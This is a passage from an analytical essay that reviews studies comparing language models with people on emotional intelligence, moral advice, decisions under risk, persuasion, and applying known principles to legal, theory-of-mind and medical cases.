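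These analyses compare models only with one another, so they cannot show whether models reverse the human pattern. Even if every model that was better at mathematics was also better at judging situations, the best model could still surpass nearly every human at mathematics and fall behind most humans at judging situations. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* aims to put people and models on the same scale, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. It tries four separate skills instead.

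### Which kind of reversal survives

The idea of a reversal holds up best when it is about which abilities are common and which are rare. Few people would share the profile of a model that could do what almost nobody can but failed at what almost everybody can, even on the lowest estimates of how well test scores predict work. This would count as a reversal only if the model failed at ordinary judgment, because people also fail at practical wisdom and make mistakes about things like their own marriages.

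"Reversal" is also a slightly misleading word for this profile. Ranked against everyone else, the typical person is about average at both mathematics and judgment, so there is no typical human imbalance for a model to reverse. "Lopsided" would be more accurate, since the model's imbalance is of a degree that is uncommon in people.

The order in which abilities develop gives the claim some further support, but only for the everyday skills that children acquire before mathematics. The order also reflects how models developed, and a later model could have caught up. How lopsided current models are depends on how their judgment compares with people's in the same situations.

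## The view that the models' practical judgment matches people's

Several groups of researchers have reported evidence that language models judge situations as well as people do. If they are right, the reversal claim is wrong about half of the models' profile. The researchers gave models and people the same written problems about emotions, moral dilemmas, gambling or persuasion, and the models usually did at least as well.

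A model with practical judgment as good as the average person's would be enough to refute this part of the claim, even if it lacked the practical wisdom of Pericles.

### Emotional intelligence

Many tests of judgment describe a situation and list possible responses, as Wagner and Sternberg's tests of tacit knowledge did. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* that models could beat people on a test of judgment in social situations. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, compared six models with people on five published tests, giving each model each test ten times.

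In one question, Surbhi starts a new job and finds that nobody is particularly friendly. The test-taker picks the most effective of four actions: have fun with friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave for a better workplace. In another test, people read a paragraph about how someone thinks, feels and behaves during an event and choose the pair of emotions that fits best.

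The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the average person, which would put it ahead of about 84% of people if the scores followed a bell curve. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two standard deviations above the average person.

The human scores came from earlier studies, mostly of students. Schlegel and her colleagues also recruited 467 new participants from Britain and the United States, in five groups. Each group took a different one of the five tests as its main test and a second for comparison. The average on the main tests was 62%.

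| What the test covers | Six models | People in earlier studies | New participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most effective action | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| Telling which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Identifying mixed emotions | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Handling one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Responding to other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The new participants took shortened versions of the first two tests, so those rows are not an exact comparison. But the models did better than each group of people on every test.

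Memorization probably doesn't explain most of this lead. The questions for the first three tests are available online, so the models could have seen them in training. But the models' lead was largest on the questions about handling one's own emotions, whose publication is restricted by copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests, and few of them closely resembled the old ones. People found the new questions about as hard as the old ones on average, but with large differences between tests. New participants got 93% on ChatGPT's version of the first test and 47% on its version of the third.

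The large gap on the fourth test has another possible cause. In one of its questions, a boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project, and you choose the two thoughts you would have. The scoring rewards accepting the situation or thinking of something positive, and penalizes blaming yourself or the boss. Someone who admits that they would brood loses points even if they know that brooding doesn't help, whereas a model can pick the healthy thoughts.

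Schlegel and colleagues see consistency as an advantage for models. People often do worse than they could because they are tired, upset or busy, whereas a model could give its best performance every time. That would matter a great deal in an adviser, but the study shows such consistency only on multiple-choice questions, not in a long conversation with someone who is upset.

### Moral advice

In research on moral advice, the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) took 50 social dilemmas from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one dilemma with two answers, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. People found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

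In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable. The raters did not know who had written each explanation, and they preferred GPT-4's to those of human writers. But the human writers were undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to GPT-4's style.

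Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human competitor, the New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. He answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. They had 900 people rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters considered GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

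*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) identifies two more specific problems. People without training in ethics may miss subtle flaws in an argument. GPT-4o's training data might also have included Appiah's answers, since it covered the period when at least some of the columns were published.

They tried to fix both problems in their own study, using 20 letters that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its answers would resemble his in style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 experts from universities and the clergy. None knew which answers came from the model.

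Some participants rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others saw both answers and chose the one they found more useful. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time (60% among people recruited online, 51% among students and 56% among experts). Only 11 experts made these choices, so the true rate among experts could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

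When the styles were similar and the raters were better qualified, the model had little or no advantage, but it showed no sign of a disadvantage. Even a tie weakens the reversal claim, because few people could write moral advice as well as Appiah, and a model that equals him is well above the average person at this task.

However, the ratings measure how useful the advice seemed, and nobody followed it to see how well it worked. People's judgments also depended on whether they knew who had written the advice. In a second experiment with 642 people, 53% preferred Appiah's answer when labels showed who had written each one, compared with 46% without labels.

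### Decisions under uncertainty and risk

Ratings of advice depend on the raters' opinions, whereas points in a game do not. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three laboratory tasks. The participants came from two Chinese universities and were about 19 years old on average. Each did one task, so 120 people faced the models in each:

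- In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Two decks pay more per card but have penalties that make them worse in the long run, which players must learn from experience. All five models did better than people.
- In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players can see how many there are of each color. They choose a color and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than people, GPT-4o about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lower.
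- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by a hidden rule, such as color or shape. The rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. Four models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well.

The researchers reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs so that the models could not rely on published versions. They conclude that the models can manage uncertainty, judge risk and adapt to change.

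The betting results make the conclusion about risk doubtful. People bet about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models adjusted their bets much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. Li and colleagues call this near-optimal because betting as much as possible on the more common color gives the highest average score.

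But an average can be a poor guide to what will probably happen. At six to four, a 95% bet increases a player's points by 19% on average. But one loss takes 95% of the player's points, and a player who wins one round and loses the next has less than 10% of the original points left. Someone who wanted their savings to grow steadily would bet about 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one, which is closer to what people did.

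Large bets may be reasonable in a game where only points are at stake, but a person betting real savings would first have to consider how much they can afford to lose. The models' high scores therefore show something like what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to reach a given goal, rather than good judgment about which goal to pursue.

People and models also made different kinds of errors in the card-sorting task. People made more random mistakes, while every model except DeepSeek-R1 more often erred by applying the old rule after it had changed. The models still made fewer errors overall in most cases, so this difference isn't evidence of worse judgment.

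Li and colleagues chose tasks with little context so that they could separate uncertainty from risk and from changing rules. Their study has the most objective scores of any described here, but it provides the least evidence about situated judgment, because players never need to understand another person or work out what kind of problem they face.

### Persuasion

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, tested newer models on real conversations. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 200 discussions in which one reply had earned a delta and another had not, and asked models to pick the successful reply.

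The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, was right 76% of the time. The best of three human participants got 75%, and the three averaged 60%. In a second task, models and people read the original post and one reply, then predicted what the poster would believe, feel and intend next. Each question had four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model on all three kinds of question, but the best human score was higher each time:

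| Prediction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best person | Average of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83% | 85% | 70% |
| Emotion | 59% | 65% | 60% |
| Intent | 80.5% | 85% | 72.5% |

The human sample is far too small to show that models are better at choosing persuasive arguments and people are better at understanding each other. All three participants were computer science students, and each judged only 20 pairs of replies. The best score, 75%, was 15 correct answers, and one more would have put that student ahead of Qwen. The reversal claim is also about ordinary people, so the students' average is a more relevant comparison than the best score. Claude did clearly better than that average on belief and intent, and about equally well on emotion.

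Part of the models' success at picking persuasive replies could come from choosing the longer one. The successful replies were 56% longer on average, and always choosing the longer reply would be right 65.5% of the time, more often than the average participant. The researchers repeated the test without 33 pairs in which the successful reply was far longer. Qwen still got 71% of the remaining pairs right, while always choosing the longer reply would have been right in only about 59% of them, so Qwen must have used more than length.

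The emotion scores are also hard to interpret because the correct emotion was not always clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the answer key after reading what the poster said next. When the three students later checked a sample, they could also see that reply, yet any two of them chose the same emotion only about 72% of the time. Some of Claude's apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable readings.

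Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that persuading people does not by itself show social wisdom. A delta means that a reply changed someone's mind, but the new opinion could be worse than the old one.

### What the tests leave out

In most of these studies, someone else had noticed the problem before the model saw the case. The test question about Surbhi states that his colleagues are unfriendly. People write to The Ethicist because they already suspect that something is morally wrong, and they select the facts that seem to matter. The model is like the passenger on the full bus who has already noticed the elderly woman. It may judge the described case well and still overlook the same problem in a long series of office emails.

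Defenders of the models can reply that human advisers also work from descriptions. Appiah had only the reader's letter, and a lawyer often has only the client's account. If Appiah's answer shows good judgment, an equally good answer from GPT-4 should count as good judgment too. This reply works for advice, although a good adviser also asks about missing facts, which neither Appiah nor GPT-4 could do in the experiments. It is less convincing for agents, which often have to find the relevant facts themselves before they act.

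Lists of options also make the work easier. A person in Surbhi's position may never think of starting a conversation, but can easily recognize it as a good idea once somebody suggests it. This criticism applies to the emotion tests and to *PERSO*, but not to the studies of moral advice. Fluent prose might impress people who rate advice, but it cannot help a model choose a deck of cards. No single flaw explains all the results, which is a good reason to take the results seriously.

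The answer keys are harder to defend. Experts decided which of Surbhi's options was best, and the answers to the other emotion tests came from psychological theories. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You could listen until he is calmer and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for coffee. Sensible people could disagree about which is better. A model trained on psychology textbooks may have an advantage in predicting which answer a psychologist would choose.

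That advantage need not be suspicious, since an expert's opinion is often the best standard available. Questions that people found harder also tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of 0.46, which is some evidence that both respond to the same features of a question. But agreement with a consensus can hide mistakes about particular cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate the morality of 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts better and bad acts worse than people did.

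### Whether the same standard should apply

Defenders also reply that rejecting a model's high score on an emotional intelligence test looks like a double standard. Psychologists accept the same score from a person as evidence that the person understands emotions.

Psychologists use these tests because they expect people who score well to handle real situations better. But as Mancoridis and colleagues argued about exams, a test that works for people may not work for a model that makes different kinds of mistakes. Researchers would have to show that models with higher scores also behave better outside the test.

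The evidence for people is also weaker than the defenders' reply suggests. Among the 467 new participants, four of the five emotion tests had an internal consistency between 0.41 and 0.57. Internal consistency measures how strongly people who do well on some of a test's questions tend to do well on the others, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. People's scores on different emotion tests also had an average correlation of only about 0.3. Random errors mostly cancel out in group averages, so they can't explain why the models did better. But low consistency makes it doubtful that the tests measure one general ability, and a high score can be expected to carry over to other situations only if they do.

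The studies still refute a broad version of the reversal claim. When someone else had described a problem, models from 2023 to 2025 could judge it about as well as the average person, and sometimes as well as an expert. The claim remains plausible only if it is limited to what these tests leave out, such as noticing a problem, finding the relevant facts, or acting on a judgment over many steps.

### What a fair test would need

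Researchers could test that narrower claim by giving people and models the same raw material, such as a month of messages from a small company. The messages would contain the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones, and nobody would say in advance what the problem was or whether there was one. Both groups could ask questions before writing recommendations. An editor would make the style of the recommendations more uniform, and experienced managers would then judge them without knowing who had written them. The researchers would also report how often the managers disagreed, because a model should not lose points for taking one side of a reasonable dispute.

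The choice of people tested matters as much as the choice of test material. A large sample of ordinary adults would show whether a model is worse than most people, while a sample of experienced managers would show how far it is from expertise. Everyone would need a reason to try hard and clear instructions to recommend the best action rather than the one they would probably take. The test would also have to use material that is new to the models and include the latest models.

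Researchers should then try some of the recommendations, perhaps in a realistic simulation, to find out whether the managers' favorites work better. If they don't, the test would measure how well people and models can please managers.

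## Whether models can apply the principles they know

The two errors Aristotle describes about heavy water need different remedies. Someone who doesn't know that heavy water is bad needs to be taught that it is. More teaching won't help if they already know this but can't tell that the water in front of them is heavy, because then they need to look more carefully at the water.

Similarly, if a model's weakness is in judgment, it should keep making the same mistakes even when it has the facts it needs. In 2026 several research groups tried to test this by holding knowledge fixed. This method measures the application gap more directly than asking a model to define a concept and then use it.

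Aristotle's example leaves out an important possibility. Someone could know that heavy water is bad and be able to tell that this water is heavy, but drink it anyway because they never thought about its weight.

### Supplying the missing facts

An ordinary exam score doesn't show whether a model got a question wrong because it lacked the knowledge or because it applied it poorly. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,340 questions from Korean exams and found that about 61% required only recall. The questions that required the most application also tended to require more specialised knowledge, so a model could do worse on them for either reason.

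The researchers therefore created new questions from existing ones that models had found difficult. They had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules behind each existing question, then write harder questions that needed no knowledge outside the list. They discarded any that a much weaker model could answer, and Korean annotators checked a sample of the rest. This left 287 multiple-choice questions.

One set concerns how investigators recover traces of accelerants, such as petrol, from the remains of a fire. The correct answer is always adsorption, in which vapour sticks to the surface of charcoal, but the questions demand different amounts of application:

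- The original question says that charcoal hangs in the space above the debris, and asks which method this is.
- A harder version mentions only small black granules in a metal mesh, so the reader has to realise that they do the job of charcoal.
- The hardest version says that the material is activated carbon, but adds a hot water bath, droplets inside the lid and a vial of solvent. Each of these details suggests a different method.

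The version with the granules closely resembles the error Aristotle describes about the particular water, since a model can know what charcoal does but fail to recognize that the granules are charcoal. In the hardest version, the model must also decide which of several rules applies.

Thirty of the original questions had new versions at both harder levels. For these, GPT-5.4 classified the causes of three Korean models' wrong answers, based on the answers and the reasoning behind them. Failed application accounted for 37% of the mistakes on the original questions, 60% on the harder versions and 77% on the hardest, while the share caused by missing or false knowledge fell from 42% to 14%. The models' accuracy also fell, averaging about 46% on the harder versions and 28% on the hardest. So application failed in roughly a third of all answers at the harder level and in more than half at the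 hardest.

Kim and colleagues also tested eight models in two conditions that gave them help. In one, each question came with three relevant facts, and in the other it also came with statements about how those facts apply. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of the 209 hardest questions five of the models got wrong.

| Model | No help | Three facts | Facts and how they apply |
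|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 150 | 78 | 48 |
| K-EXAONE | 114 | 51 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 | 65 | 40 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 12 | 6 |

K-EXAONE, one of the Korean models, made 114 mistakes without help. When given three facts, it made 63 fewer (55%). Adding statements about how the facts apply removed another 24, leaving 27. This suggests that more than half of its mistakes came from lacking the facts. Yet GPT-5.4 had classified only 16% of the same 114 mistakes as missing or false knowledge, and 75% as failed application.

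One explanation is that supplying a rule with a question also prompts the model to use it. K-EXAONE may have known many of the rules but overlooked them. GPT-5.4 may also have attributed too many mistakes to application. Either way, the classification probably overstates how often models misapply a rule they have been given. The 51 mistakes that remained when the facts were supplied are a better estimate, although some may still reflect missing knowledge, because the model was given only three of the roughly eight facts typically listed for a question.

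Supplying the facts helped most when only one rule applied. With the facts, K-EXAONE made only 6 mistakes on those 78 questions and GPT-6.1 Sol made none. Seven of the eight models got at least 83% right. These models could therefore usually recognize when a case fell under a rule they had been given, and most of their remaining trouble was in choosing between rules.

The fire question shows this problem. Without help, A.X K1, another Korean model, chose the method that collects the vapour above the debris. Given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It chose adsorption only after reading that the method depends on how the traces are captured, not where. But that statement is itself a rule for choosing between rules, so one could also say that the model had lacked more general knowledge. Kant's regress makes it hard to draw a sharp line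 between knowledge and application, since an examiner can always turn some of the judgment a question requires into another rule.

### Choosing the wrong law

Lawyers regularly have to choose between an old law and its replacement, because the old one may still govern earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this problem using Chinese civil judgments. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but those statutes generally still apply to events before then. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a 2016 guarantee would usually have to apply the older law.

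The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the older statutes and half the Civil Code. For random samples of these cases, they gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and asked it to list the legal provisions that applied. The score was the number of provisions the model got right, including the version, divided by the number of distinct provisions that either the model or the court cited. For example, if the court cited two articles of the old Contract Law, and the model cited one of them and an unrelated article of the Civil Code, the model would score one third.

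All nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed the case and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Civil Code where older law applied.

Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause. In separate multiple-choice tests, the models could tell which version of the law a provision came from at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when each version applies, though there were only 16 of these, which is few for a subject with many exceptions. More importantly, a question about whether a law applies to past events states the issue, while a model given only the facts of a case has to notice the issue itself.

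Huang and colleagues then added a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law covers them, without saying which version to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.24 to 0.42 when it reasoned at length. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 0.02 to about 0.1.

For Gemini and GPT-5.4, much of the problem therefore resembles that of the person who never thinks to ask how heavy the water is. They had the rule and could read about the events, but did not use either to question whether the newer law applied. However, this comparison uses only cases governed by older law, so a reminder that made models cite old statutes more often, whether or not they applied, would also raise their scores.

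### Predicting what someone will do

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) distinguish recognizing what someone believes from using that knowledge to predict or evaluate what they do. Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of very short stories in which a character lacks a piece of information.

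Suppose a carton of milk has gone sour and a shopper puts it in her basket. We could ask a model whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or report it, and, if she pays for it, whether that is reasonable.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of its predictions and 26.2% of its judgments about reasonableness were right. Every question had two options, so guessing would have produced about 50%. Something must have consistently led the model to the wrong answer. It may have predicted what the shopper would do if she knew everything the reader knows. Saxena and colleagues found this kind of mistake when they reviewed the models' errors.

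Reminding Llama what the character knew raised its prediction accuracy from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model could already state this fact when asked, so the reminder only gave it information it could have worked out itself. But Llama still got more than a third of the predictions wrong, which suggests that failing to consider the character's beliefs was only part of the problem.

On SimpleToM, the three models in the study were 21 to 72 percentage points more accurate at recognition than at application. All three are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

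### Advice that people can follow

People who ask for advice rarely explain everything that limits their choices. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages from imaginary people whose circumstances keep them from using rights they formally have, basing those circumstances on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. The messages only hint at the obstacle, so the model has to infer it and then suggest something the person can do.

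In one message, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that overlooks the ban might tell her to ask her university's international office for help with an emergency visa. In another, a Pakistani child in debt bondage at a brick kiln asks for help, and models suggest that he communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

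To check that the hints were fair, the researchers asked current and recent residents of the regions who they thought was writing. These residents recognized the situation in 94.5% of 200 randomly chosen messages. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the advice of 15 models from 1 to 5, once for how well the model understood the situation and once for whether the person could follow the advice.

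All 15 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash itself, scored lower on feasible advice than on understanding. The average drop was 0.81 points, or 24%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.15 for understanding and 3.63 for feasibility, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.41 and 4.17.

Part of the drop could come from the scoring, because a 4 may be easier to get for understanding than for feasibility. Some people in these situations may also have no good option. The judge's scores agreed well with those of people from the regions on a subset, which makes them more trustworthy but doesn't make the two scales comparable.

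It is also unclear how much of the drop is a failure of application. A model could correctly infer that the writer is stateless but not know that the police might detain a stateless person. It would then be missing a general fact about the place, but it would give the same bad advice as a model that knew about the danger and failed to use that knowledge. Researchers could separate these explanations as Kim and colleagues did, by giving models the facts about local institutions and seeing which mistakes remain.

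### Tests where the gap disappears or reverses

Saxena and colleagues also ran their models on other tests of theory of mind, where the gap between recognition and application was often much smaller. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories, the gap ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, which follows a character's changing state of mind over several scenes, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about how mental states change or affect one another than on questions about identifying them.

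A small gap between recognition and application doesn't necessarily mean a model does well, because it can be equally bad at both. Llama got only about 20% of all the DynToM questions right. When the researchers supplied tables of the characters' mental states, it scored 22%. If the tables contained what the model needed, it mostly failed at reasoning from them.

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied Aristotle's categories to urban planning. They treated the principles of planning as systematic knowledge, the combining of different disciplines as craft, and planning practice as practical wisdom. They tested 25 mostly small models at five levels, from remembering to evaluating, and concluded that the models lacked practical wisdom.

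The scores do not support this conclusion well. On questions set in China, Qwen3-32B scored 97.5% for remembering facts, 95.1% for applying knowledge to planning problems and 39.5% for evaluating. Deng and colleagues say the evaluating level tests practical wisdom most directly, but its questions describe something and ask for its technical name. One describes a city with several loosely connected centres, and the correct answer is "multiple nuclei model". A planner could judge wisely what such a city needs without remembering the term. The levels also use different kinds of question, so their scores are not directly comparable, but this model scored almost as well on applying as on remembering.

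In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models try to improve the settings of a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor, and of the process that trains a machine-learning system. The models also explained their choices. He compared how often their changes worked with how often their explanations matched the measurements, and he reports gaps in both directions.

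When the measurements gave little information about the causes, the changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were right. When they gave a lot, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the changes succeeded. The gap therefore shifted by 61 points between the two settings, though the uncertainty range is wide, from about 33 to 91 points.

A model that makes an effective change for the wrong reason is like the person in Aristotle's example who knows that chicken is healthy but not why. A model that diagnoses a problem correctly but chooses a bad remedy is more like a doctor who has theory without experience. However, a correct diagnosis often doesn't determine the remedy. An engineer may rightly conclude that a system is learning too fast and still have to guess how much to slow it down. So an unsuccessful change doesn't show that the model failed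 to apply what it knew, because it may not have known how large the change should be. Having only two kinds of software to compare also makes it hard to tell whether the reversal is due to how visible the causes are or to some other difference.

### Whether stronger models have a smaller gap

GPT-6.1 Sol showed almost no gap in either study that included it. On the Korean questions, it got 91.0% right without help when one rule applied and 92.3% when several competed. On the messages about constrained lives, its score dropped 5% from understanding to feasible advice, compared with 26% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

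Other strong models still had a gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92.3% of the Korean questions right when one rule applied and 81.8% when several competed. Some of that difference may come from the particular questions. On the 30 sets that used the same knowledge at both levels, its score fell from 93.3% to 81.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Only A.X K1 showed a statistically clear drop on those sets. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have had an advantage, because another OpenAI model wrote and checked the questions.

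The advice scores don't fall into a simple pattern either. The four weakest models scored between 28% and 37% lower on feasibility than on understanding, but these percentages are high partly because their understanding scores were low. Measured in points, LFM2-24B, the weakest model overall, dropped 0.60, while many of the models in the middle dropped about 1. A model that barely understands a situation has few points to lose, so the gap can grow when its understanding first improves and shrink only when its advice catches up.

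More feasible advice was not always safer. The judge also scored safety out of 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.08, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 3.06 with much less feasible advice. Claude Opus 4.8 gave considerably more feasible advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly lower on safety. People can be punished by their family or employer for following feasible advice, so a smaller gap between understanding and feasibility does not show whether someone should take the advice.

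In the legal study, better reasoners were hardly any better at applying the rule about dates unless something prompted them to think about dates. Huang and colleagues found that, without reminders, the models' scores on the older cases correlated only weakly (0.15 to 0.19) with their results on three well-known reasoning tests. The best of these scores on the older cases, 0.29, came from a small version of Qwen3 that did not reason at length before answering. With reminders, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76.

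The legal study used older models than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so newer ones may do better. Still, its results suggest that a gap is most likely to persist when a case has no obvious sign of difficulty, even if a model is very good at resolving the difficulties it identifies. The Korean questions with competing rules contain details that support different answers, which gives a careful reader a reason to hesitate. But a dispute that reached court after 2021 looks like an ordinary Civil Code case unless the reader checks when the events happened.

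These studies score models against answer keys, court decisions or a judge's ratings, and do not compare them with people doing the same tasks. They show that many models have the application gap, but not that the gap is larger in models than in people, as the reversal claim requires.

### What reminders, examples and training recover

Researchers can try to help a model apply what it knows by giving it reminders, showing it solved examples or training it further. Saxena and colleagues tried all three. When Llama's prompt included answered questions about similar stories, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%. But its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, which requires the same knowledge, fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

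For the training, the researchers added a small set of adjustable numbers to the model, tuned them on the answered questions just before each test question, and reset them afterwards. Combined with a reminder, this raised Llama's prediction accuracy to 69.7%, compared with 63.2% for the reminder alone. Across all the SimpleToM questions, training added 1.3 to 5.5 points to each of the three models' scores with the reminder, so most of the improvement came from words in the prompt. On another test, which asks what one character thinks another believes, training helped GPT-oss-20B more than examples did, while the other two models did better with examples.

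When a reminder fixes a mistake, the model must have had most of the ability it needed, which is evidence against the view that models cannot apply principles at all. It is weaker evidence of good judgment, because whoever wrote the reminder had already noticed what mattered. For example, a client who knew to tell a model to check the dates would have done part of a lawyer's job.

Some reminders can be permanent. A law firm could instruct its model, in every case, to establish when the events happened. This works for mistakes that people have already identified, but nobody knows in advance which reminder the model will need for an unfamiliar kind of case.

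## Whether models judge well in situations nobody has described for them

A reminder to check the dates in a legal case helps only if someone has already realised that the dates matter. Practical wisdom includes noticing such things without being told. Written tests of judgment seldom require this, so models could match people on them and still judge badly when they have to find the important facts themselves.

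A model that acts badly in a situation nobody has described for it may have had the facts but not seen which ones mattered. It may also never have received the facts, or it may have understood the situation and skilfully pursued a bad goal, which Aristotle would call cleverness. The reversal claim attributes only the first of these failures to models.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

The stories researchers use to test moral judgment usually contain few irrelevant details, and words such as "steal" or "lie" make the moral issue easy to spot. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models depend on this help.

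Six models and a group of ordinary people responded to twelve published stories. Each model or person listed the morally relevant features of a story, said how important each feature was and why, reached a conclusion, and named any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. Four models did better than people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had the largest lead, with raters expected to prefer its list of features to a person's an estimated 58% of the time.

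In a second experiment, the researchers used stories from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the stories to remove morally loaded words and hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its answers would win only about 41% of comparisons with human answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at judging how important the features were. But all six models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

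The narrower reversal claim predicts this pattern, since the models could still reason about what they had noticed, but some of them noticed less. However, the researchers had four to six people respond to each of the published stories and kept only the best answer, judged partly by whether it identified substantive moral features. They recruited people for the new stories in the same way. Claude therefore lost narrowly to the best of several people on a quality the researchers had used to choose that person's answer, and it could still have been better than the average person.

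Professional philosophers also answered the new stories, and raters judged their answers no better than those of ordinary people. Training in ethics may not help people notice what matters, or the raters may have been unable to recognize better answers, which would also cast doubt on the models' scores. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions instead of a human baseline. That would avoid the problem with raters, but it couldn't test the reversal claim, which compares models with people.

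The experiment also gave the models a hint that real situations don't provide. Its instructions to list morally relevant features implied that there were some to find.

### Patients who leave things out

People who ask a chatbot about their health have to describe their own symptoms, often without knowing which ones matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied these conversations by giving 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

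The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. They did significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the information disappeared before the model gave its answer:

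| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these, sometimes because the model had asked.

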